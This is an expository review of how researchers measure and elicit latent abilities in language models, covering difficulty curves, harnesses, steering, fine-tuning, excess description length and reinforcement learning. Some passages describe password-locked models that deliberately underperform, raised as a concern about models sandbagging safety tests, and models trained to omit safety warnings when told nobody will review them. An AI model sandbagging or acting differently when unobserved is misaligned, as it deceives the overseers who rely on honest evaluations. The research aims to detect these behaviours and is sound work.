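$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(d-\theta)}}$$

where *d* is the demand, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *θ* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average accuracy on the questions behind that curve was 62%, and adding many more level-5 questions would push the average below 40%. The estimated ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

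Suppose *k* is 1.5. A model with an ability of 4.3 then solves 97% of level-2 questions, 88% of level-3 questions and 26% of level-5 questions. If we pair each level-5 question it solves with a random level-3 question, it will fail 12% of those level-3 questions. Its consistency score would be 88%, about what GPT-4 Turbo got in programming, even though its chance of success always falls as difficulty rises. So there can be a real order of difficulty within an ability even with many individual exceptions.

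The curves are evidence for this kind of order, with two reservations. A logistic curve can only rise or fall, so the evidence has to come from the success rates it was fitted to. For each level *l*, the researchers kept only questions whose other demands were no higher than *l*, so a level-4 science question may also require level-4 reasoning, while a level-2 question can't. Some of the drop along the science curve may therefore be due to reasoning.

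The order is also clearer in some abilities than in others. Success fell steeply as questions required more attention and searching, but only gently as they required more knowledge of social science. That difference makes sense if knowledge is mostly separate facts, since knowing an obscure fact about history doesn't require knowing a common one.

More recent models show a similar pattern on logic puzzles. *TopoBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and accuracy fell sharply from easy to medium and hard puzzles for nearly all models and puzzle types. The difficulty levels ordered puzzles fairly reliably within a type, but they were not comparable across types. Every model scored near zero beyond the easy level in Loopy, where the player draws a closed loop, while some models still solved medium and hard puzzles in Bridges, where the player connects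 a network.

Demand profiles help explain why there is no single order across abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition problems, demands more reasoning than the science test GPQA but less scientific knowledge, and the model scored 62% on OlymMATH Easy and 59% on GPQA. Neither test is simply harder, because one task is clearly harder than another only if it demands at least as much of every ability and more of at least one. Most pairs of real tasks don't meet that condition.

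### Why correlated abilities need not come in order

Another common way to describe what models can do is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why models that do well on some tests also do well on others. According to the supplement to the 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found only one. Maimon and colleagues (2025) arrived at eight skills. The number depends on which models and tests the researchers include, so it can change as new models appear.

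Even a stable set of factors would say nothing about sequence, because the correlation between A and B is the same as the correlation between B and A. Take two invented groups of 100 models:

| | Pass A and B | Pass A only | Pass B only | Pass neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Second group | 38 | 12 | 12 | 38 | 0.52 |

In the first group, no model passes B but fails A, as expected if A were a prerequisite, but the correlation is weak because almost every model passes A. In the second group, the correlation is more than twice as strong, even though 12 models pass B but fail A. So a test for order has to count the models that pass only the supposedly later skill, as an implicational scale does.

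Li and colleagues' conclusion that models lack the scaffolding that supports development in children has the same problem, because it rests on weak correlations between several early abilities and the later ones. They also found that scores on most of the 12 abilities strongly predicted results on public benchmarks, and took this as evidence that core knowledge is essential to higher abilities. Neither finding shows whether a model needs one ability to acquire another. The low scores on permanence alongside high scores on tool use are more relevant, provided that the questions measure those abilities.

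### Is human difficulty the wrong yardstick?

A defender of the staged view can reply that these tests apply a human order to systems that learn differently. Children handle objects for years before they read about machines, while a language model reads descriptions of machines from the start and may never have to track a ball hidden under a cup. The model could therefore develop abilities in a regular order that looks irregular when compared with a child's.

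This answers the core-knowledge results well. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise don't assume that people and AI systems share a structure of abilities, although they tie their levels to human success rates. It answers Yang and colleagues less well, because they defined "easier" by the steps a solution needs. Difficulty measured by human standards also helps predict which questions a language model will solve. A statistical model that used only the demand ratings ranked a question the language model solved above one it failed about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On benchmarks the statistical model had not seen, the figure was 75%.

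Researchers could instead look for a measure of difficulty inside the model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that difficulty corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity. Pushing a small mathematics model's activity towards the "easy" end of that direction made its answers shorter and more accurate. Such a measure could rank problems separately for each model, but researchers would still have to show that it predicts which ones the model learns first.

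A shared order for models also has to fit more than one model, whether or not it matches the human order. Like Gemma and phi-2, GPT-4o and QVQ-72B seem to fit opposite orders, in their case for perspective-taking and intentions. Changing the standard of comparison can't remove this kind of conflict. Where models' scores do fit the same order, researchers would have to derive that order from one group of models and test it on another, because anyone can find an order in scores they have already seen.

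## How do prompting, sampling and fine-tuning bring out abilities a model does not reliably show?

When a model fails a question, it may lack the skill, or something about the test may have prevented it from showing the skill. A tester can investigate by changing the conditions, from the wording of the prompt to the parameters of the network. Each change supplies something the default prompt lacked, so a change that works also gives a clue to what went wrong.

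### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such obstacles task demands, meaning challenges in a test that are unrelated to the skill the tester wants to measure. Putting the sums in an arithmetic test into a story changes its task demands even if the sums stay the same, whereas using bigger numbers makes the test more difficult.

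Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hold back younger children more than older ones. They gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, high-demand and low-demand versions of four tests. In two reasoning tests, the model had to write the answer itself in the high-demand version, while in the low-demand version the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options. In one reasoning question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The other two tests covered grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. For these, the researchers asked the model about the text in the high-demand version and read its probabilities directly in the low-demand version.

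The gap between the two versions generally shrank as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant in every test except the one with the chair and the coat. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction. In both, the low-demand version gave better results earlier in training. Emergence time therefore depends on the format of the test as well as the skill.

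Guessing may explain part of the gap in the reasoning tests. A model that understands nothing will pick the right option of two about half the time but will almost never write the right answer by chance, so it would show a large gap without having any hidden skill. The small models' results on questions like the one about the coat fit this explanation. These models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other answers by a much wider margin. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in both versions, but its trend was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

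### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

The idea behind the grammar comparison comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, a 2023 study by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy. A model needs only the grammar to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but to answer a question about which word comes next, it also has to report on that grammar.

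Hu and Levy compared prompting with reading the model's probabilities directly, using six models and four tasks. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well. The two methods' results diverged more as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Prompts worked better when they showed a good and a bad sentence together rather than one at a time. They concluded that a model's failure on such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar.

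Their largest open model had only 3 billion parameters, and the others were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Reading the probabilities was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for models at or above that size. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25. A model's answers to prompts predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random seed. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is real, but distinct from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities.

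Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found cases in which prompting worked much better than comparing probabilities, even in models well below 70 billion parameters. Pasternak gave 17 models pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is true, but "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" may be false. Every model beat chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences, and for small models this worked better than prompting. But Gemma 4 31B did far better when prompted to choose between the sentences, getting up to 95.3% right.

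Pasternak attributes this to models seldom using capitals or bold type for emphasis unless the prompt already contains them. Without such a prompt, both sentences are improbable, which makes the comparison noisy. To test this, he marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell under both methods, but further when he compared probabilities. Reading probabilities therefore works best on text that the model might have written.

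Neither method is best for every question. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither was consistently better on scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Researchers can't answer some questions from probabilities at all. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of a sentence where "he" could refer to either John or Bill. The model assigns one probability to "he", whichever man it refers to, so the researcher has to ask the model which man is meant.

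### Changing the prompt or the number of attempts

Rewording the prompt is the smallest change. Clearer wording helps when the model has misread the question or answered in the wrong format. Rewording can also remove a cue that makes the answer worse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

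Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They don't count a prompt as reasonable if it effectively provides the capability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single French words, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French-English dictionary.

Worked examples in a prompt can specify a task, and they can also supply information needed to do it. Three French words with their translations show the model the task and the answer format, which helps when a description isn't enough. If the model then translates a fourth word, it must have learned that word in training. With an invented language, the examples would also have to supply the vocabulary. Success with worked examples is therefore good evidence of a latent ability only if the model could not have worked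 out the answers from the examples.

Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down the result of one step and use it as input for the next. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. Writing out the steps therefore helps with problems that have too many steps for a single pass, and may be why reasoning models did better on Khandelwal and Pavlick's two-step questions. It is much less likely to help if the model never learned a fact it needs, such as who directed a film.

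Repeated sampling changes neither the prompt nor the model. It supplies more attempts, which helps when the model succeeds only occasionally, and pass@k measures how much. To get a usable answer, though, someone or something has to pick the right one from the batch. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, and an automatic checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

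$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29$$

The checker raises the success rate from 2% to 29%, but most of the answers it accepts are still wrong. A perfect checker would raise the rate to 100% whenever the batch contained a correct answer, so the result depends on the checker as well as the model.

Taking the most common answer from many samples needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

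### Tools and memory on ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes inputs to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. It may add tools, such as a program that runs code, which help when the model makes mistakes in long calculations. It may also add memory, which helps when the model loses information it had already worked out.

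ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much memory can matter. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, as well as on how much of each game the player completes. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different results, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists by the amount of reasoning the model was set to do:

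| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations (compaction) so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

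Above the lowest setting, more reasoning raised the score considerably in the standard harness, but it hardly mattered with the adapter because the score was already close to the maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's gain at that setting probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

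OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

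The features that OpenAI describes give the model access to its own earlier work but don't supply the rules or the solutions, so the ability to work out the games has to come from the model. Sol's score of only 38.3% with similar features supports this, though it was on a different set of games. In the standard harness, without the adapter, Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model, Astra, scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. The adapter added another 37 points, bringing Astra to 99.9%. TNW warns against crediting the whole rise from 7.8% to 99.9% to the model, since the two figures come from different harnesses.

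Other harnesses may make an even bigger difference. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The vendor's claim needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

If capability means what a model can do under feasible conditions, Astra is capable of solving these games, and the standard harness understates its ability. But 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model under the same conditions, which is why ARC Prize designed the standard harness. That figure is also the better guide for a user whose software discards the model's reasoning.

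Tools make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote its own programs to search for routes through a maze and predict the movements of patrols. The computer that ran the programs did the searching. ARC Prize treats that performance as the combined work of the model and its tools.

### Steering the network's activity

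Steering changes the activity inside a network while it is answering, but leaves its parameters alone. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*, steered models with the kind of vector that Liu and colleagues used to predict learning curves. They recorded each vector from a prompt with 16 worked examples. Later they gave the model a new question without examples and added the vector *θ* to its activity *h* at one layer:

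$$\tilde{h} = h + 2\theta$$

The vector supplies some of what worked examples would, without taking up space in the prompt. It should therefore also help when the model has the skill but doesn't recognise the task. Wang and colleagues stored vectors for many tasks and trained a small classifier to choose one for each question. Across 20 tasks and four models, this improved results by an average of 11.4% over asking without examples. With a store of vectors for mathematics alone, Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. The low initial score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which worked examples would also correct.

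Stronger steering improved task results but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers also had to find the best layer for each task by trying every layer on questions with known answers. This is a practical obstacle when looking for an ability that no one has yet seen the model use.

### Testing the methods on abilities known to be there

When none of these methods improves a score, the tester usually can't tell whether the methods failed or the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in models. They trained the models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to restore the good performance without using the password. The score with the password shows how much performance there is to recover. They were motivated partly by the concern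 that a model might one day deliberately underperform in a safety test.

They first tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. It helps when a model can do a task but does something else by default. On programming and mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because each multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorise. A choice between four options carries at most two bits of information, whereas a whole program gives the model many details about how to answer.

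Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, often even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their coverage. Models fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed well below their scores with the password. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap. Adding more demonstrations did not solve either problem.

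Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no demonstrations. It helps a model that rarely succeeds by making successful answers more common. In one version, the model produced 640 answers per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. If 2% of the answers are right, a round contains about 13 correct ones, and the other 51 training answers are wrong ones picked at random. If only one answer in 10,000 is right, there is a 94% chance that a round contains no correct answers and so gives the model nothing useful to learn from.

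Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever found a correct solution. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning did not recover the ability at all.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with lighter methods, using password-locked models and a new kind they designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked for the harder-to-unlock models. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has the access to do it.

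If fine-tuning on good demonstrations fails to bring out an ability, that is therefore better evidence that the ability is missing than if prompting or steering fails. It is not proof, because abilities that researchers hide deliberately may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of four tasks, so almost any further training may partly undo the locking. In an experiment with very small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the ability as those locked afterwards.

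A checkpoint from partway through training may have only some of the parts of a skill, whereas a password-locked model has the complete skill and uses it whenever the password appears. Methods that reliably recover a locked skill could still miss a partly formed one.

These experiments also measure only how often a method misses an ability the model has, not how often it gives a false positive. False positives are a particular risk with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because either may create an ability instead of bringing out an existing one, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

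## When does fine-tuning reveal an ability, and when does it teach one?

Enough training can teach a task even to a network with random parameters, so success after training does not show that the model already had the ability. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much the training had to add. It should need to add little to bring out an existing ability, perhaps only a hint about what the task is, and much more to teach a new one.

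Counting training examples is too crude, because some examples carry much more information than others. Greenblatt and colleagues needed far more demonstrations for multiple-choice exams than for programming, although their models already had both abilities. More recently, researchers have counted the parameters that training adjusts or measured the information that the model takes in.

### How many parameters does it take?

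*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, describes fine-tuning a small, random selection of a model's parameters while the rest stay fixed. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that this recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with few parameters} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score after full fine-tuning} - \text{score before training}}$$

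If a pretrained model scores 40% and full fine-tuning raises that to 80%, fine-tuning fewer parameters to reach 60% recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, while recovering 95% required training thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped curve described the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across task formats, subject areas and model families, including reasoning models. These parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

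A hundred 16-bit numbers hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. That is far too little to store a French vocabulary or a course in algebra, so most of what the model uses must come from pretraining.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from full training. Each number controls the size of a fixed change that can extend across many layers, so training a few numbers can still alter much of the network.

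Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Their figures support this. In a second set of experiments, they list a GSM8K score of 88% for the same model without this training, so most of the rise from 76% to 91% may be due to how the model was prompted and scored.

The number of parameters that need training also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters brought the same model only to 83%, and 120 parameters only to 84%. Supervised training generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised training trains the model to reproduce every detail of a demonstration, including wording and layout that don't matter for the task, while a reward indicates only whether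 an answer was right. The model knew the same things before either kind of training, so the parameter count can't measure only what it lacked.

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. A low parameter count could therefore reflect memorization of particular problems rather than a general skill.

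### How much information does it take?

Excess description length (EDL) measures, in bits, the generalisable information a model takes in during fine-tuning. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) base it on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *q*, an ideal code can record that answer in −log₂ *q* bits. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, one with a probability of 1/64 takes 6, and one the model is certain of takes none.

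To calculate EDL, a researcher goes through the training examples in order and records what each answer costs just before the model trains on it. The sum is the cost of encoding the answers with the model as it learns. After training, the researcher measures the final model's average cost on new examples of the same kind, multiplies it by the number of training examples, and subtracts:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n L_{\text{final}}$$

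Here *p*ᵢ₋₁ is the probability that the model assigns after training on the first *i* − 1 examples, *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its answer, and *L* is the final model's average cost per new answer. Take two invented models that train on the same ten examples:

| Model | Cost of each answer in turn, in bits | Total | Cost of ten new answers at the end | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
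| Fast learner | 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 33 | 30 | 3 |

Both models start at 6 bits per answer and end at 3, so testing them only before and after training would not distinguish them. But the slow learner took in 10 bits to get there, while the fast learner took in only 3.

The final code length is measured on new examples so that memorised answers don't count. If the training answers are random choices among four options, each takes about 2 bits to encode during training, and new ones still take 2 bits afterwards. The EDL is then about zero, however long training lasts.

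### The signatures of eliciting and teaching

A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants, and further examples add almost nothing. Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern when training elicits an ability, with EDL per example falling from the start and total EDL staying small relative to the improvement.

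Teaching can look quite different. In one of their simplified models, a task consists of *K* separate facts, each training example teaches one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves *Δ* bits whenever it comes up. The expected EDL per example is then

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \Delta\,\frac{K}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

The table compares a task with 100 such facts, each worth 5 bits, with an ability that a single 3-bit example unlocks:

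| Training examples | EDL per example, elicited | EDL per example, taught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.50 |

After ten examples, the taught model has learned at most ten of the facts, so little of what it has learned generalises to new questions. The EDL per example rises as the model learns more of the facts, then falls once most examples repeat facts it has already learned. Since both columns eventually fall, a researcher who tested only large training sets could miss the difference in shape. The totals after 1,000 examples would still differ greatly, at 3 bits and about 500 bits.

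Donoway and colleagues report finding these two patterns in experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and other models. Their most convincing result comes from an intervention in which they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. This cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to eliciting. The measure therefore depends on the model's prior abilities, which a correlation across finished models could not have shown.

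*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) describes the same contrast in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

### Where the measure is ambiguous

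EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. If a researcher lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the model may reach the same final performance more slowly, which raises its EDL. The slow learner in the table of ten examples could be the same model as the fast learner, trained with a lower learning rate. Comparing models by EDL therefore requires using the same training procedure for each.

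Learning the answer format also takes information, and it produces a quick early gain that looks like elicitation even when the model goes on to learn a new skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. A skill that few test questions require adds little to the EDL, even if the model had to learn a lot.

A harder problem is that a new skill can be easy to learn. A model may never have followed the rule "reply with the third word of the question", but a handful of examples would probably teach it. Low EDL shows that the model needed little information to reach its new performance. The model may already have had the skill, or it may have had little left to learn.

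A control model helps distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models to misbehave only under certain conditions, for example by leaving out safety warnings when the prompt said that nobody would review the answer. They then fine-tuned these models and their controls on open examples of the misbehaviour. When they updated 5% of the parameters, the models with the hidden behaviour generally learned to show it faster than the controls. Updating too few parameters taught neither kind of model anything, and updating too many let the controls catch up.

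All the models could produce these behaviours, so the experiments distinguish tendencies, not abilities. But they show that the most thorough fine-tuning, though the best way to find out what a model can be made to do, is a poor way to find out what was there before.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

EDL currently covers only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter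 model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before the training than after it.

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise one score and lower the other:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model solves problem A much more reliably but no longer produces the unusual answers that occasionally solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They also found that the original models assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems the model could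 solve.

With unlimited attempts, a model would eventually write any solution, so whether a solution counts as "already in the model" depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the original models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, 128 or 1,024. "Already in the model" therefore means here that the model produces the solution at least about once in a thousand attempts.

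Lucky guesses can also distort pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Because the trained model gives less varied answers, it makes fewer lucky guesses, and pass@k can therefore favour the original model for a reason unrelated to ability.

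Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains few of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. They also found the pattern in programming, where guessing is not a concern.

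One reply, associated with the ProRL method, is to train for much longer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the guidance brings in material from outside the model, as distillation does, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' account better than the paper's title suggests.

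### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that comparisons like those of Yue and colleagues use the wrong problems, because reinforcement learning is unlikely to teach a model anything new on problems it can already solve within a few hundred attempts. They designed a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, using 25 functions with meaningless names that each change a string of characters. The function func_16 removes adjacent duplicates, so "aab" becomes "ab". Applying func_15, which puts marks around each character, to that result gives "«a»«b»".

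The researchers first taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. In this stage, they trained one version of the model on single functions and another on pairs. The tests used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two and close to zero on combinations of three or more. If independent errors on single functions were the only problem, accuracy would have been about 81% on pairs and 73% on triples, so the model lacked a reliable way to combine functions. Training on pairs raised accuracy on triples from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%.

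Supervised training on correct solutions to the same pairs hardly helped with longer chains. The reinforcement learning also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills. On the harder string problems, reinforcement learning substantially raised the original model's pass@k from near zero, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

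This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do within a feasible number of attempts, but weaker evidence that the training created the ability to combine functions. The model sometimes solved pairs before it had practised any, and a Llama model of this size has seen a lot of code with nested functions. The training may have brought out a general habit of working from the inside out and applied it to functions that the model knew only by name. The transfer to Countdown would also fit this explanation.

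More recent results also suggest that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When supervised training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual steps. The paper notes a tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some pairs, so the training had successes to reward, while a model that has never chained steps together may fail every five-part problem.

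Training a model on separate skills seldom seems to be enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed when a problem required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 74%, compared with 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Since ordinary training already reached 46%, the gain looks more like an improvement in reliability than a new ability.

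The order in which combinations appear depends on their structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models learning Countdown and sorted their solutions by shape. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of the same depth, the models remained least reliable on those with the nesting on the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)). All of these expressions use the same four operations, so knowing the operations does not determine when a model will be able to combine them in a given way.

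### When the parts are there but the combination is not

Yuan and colleagues' model is a useful test of the three measures at the stage when it had learned the 25 functions but had not yet practised them in pairs. It had the parts of a composite skill but could not reliably combine them.

If we judged by the number of parameters in the update, we would probably classify the composite skill as latent, because a small update might be enough to make the model follow the short rule "work out the inner function first, then apply the outer one to the result." But a low count would only show that the update could not have contained the functions themselves. The update could still have contained the rule for combining them, which the model lacked.

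EDL would depend on how the model learned to combine functions. If it learned one general rule, a few examples would be enough, and the EDL per example would fall from the start, as in elicitation. If it had to learn each of the 600 ordered pairs of different functions separately, the EDL per example would rise and then fall, as in teaching. A low EDL could also mean that the model had learned very little, so EDL has to be read together with final performance. This is a real possibility here because supervised training on pairs improved performance on longer chains so little.

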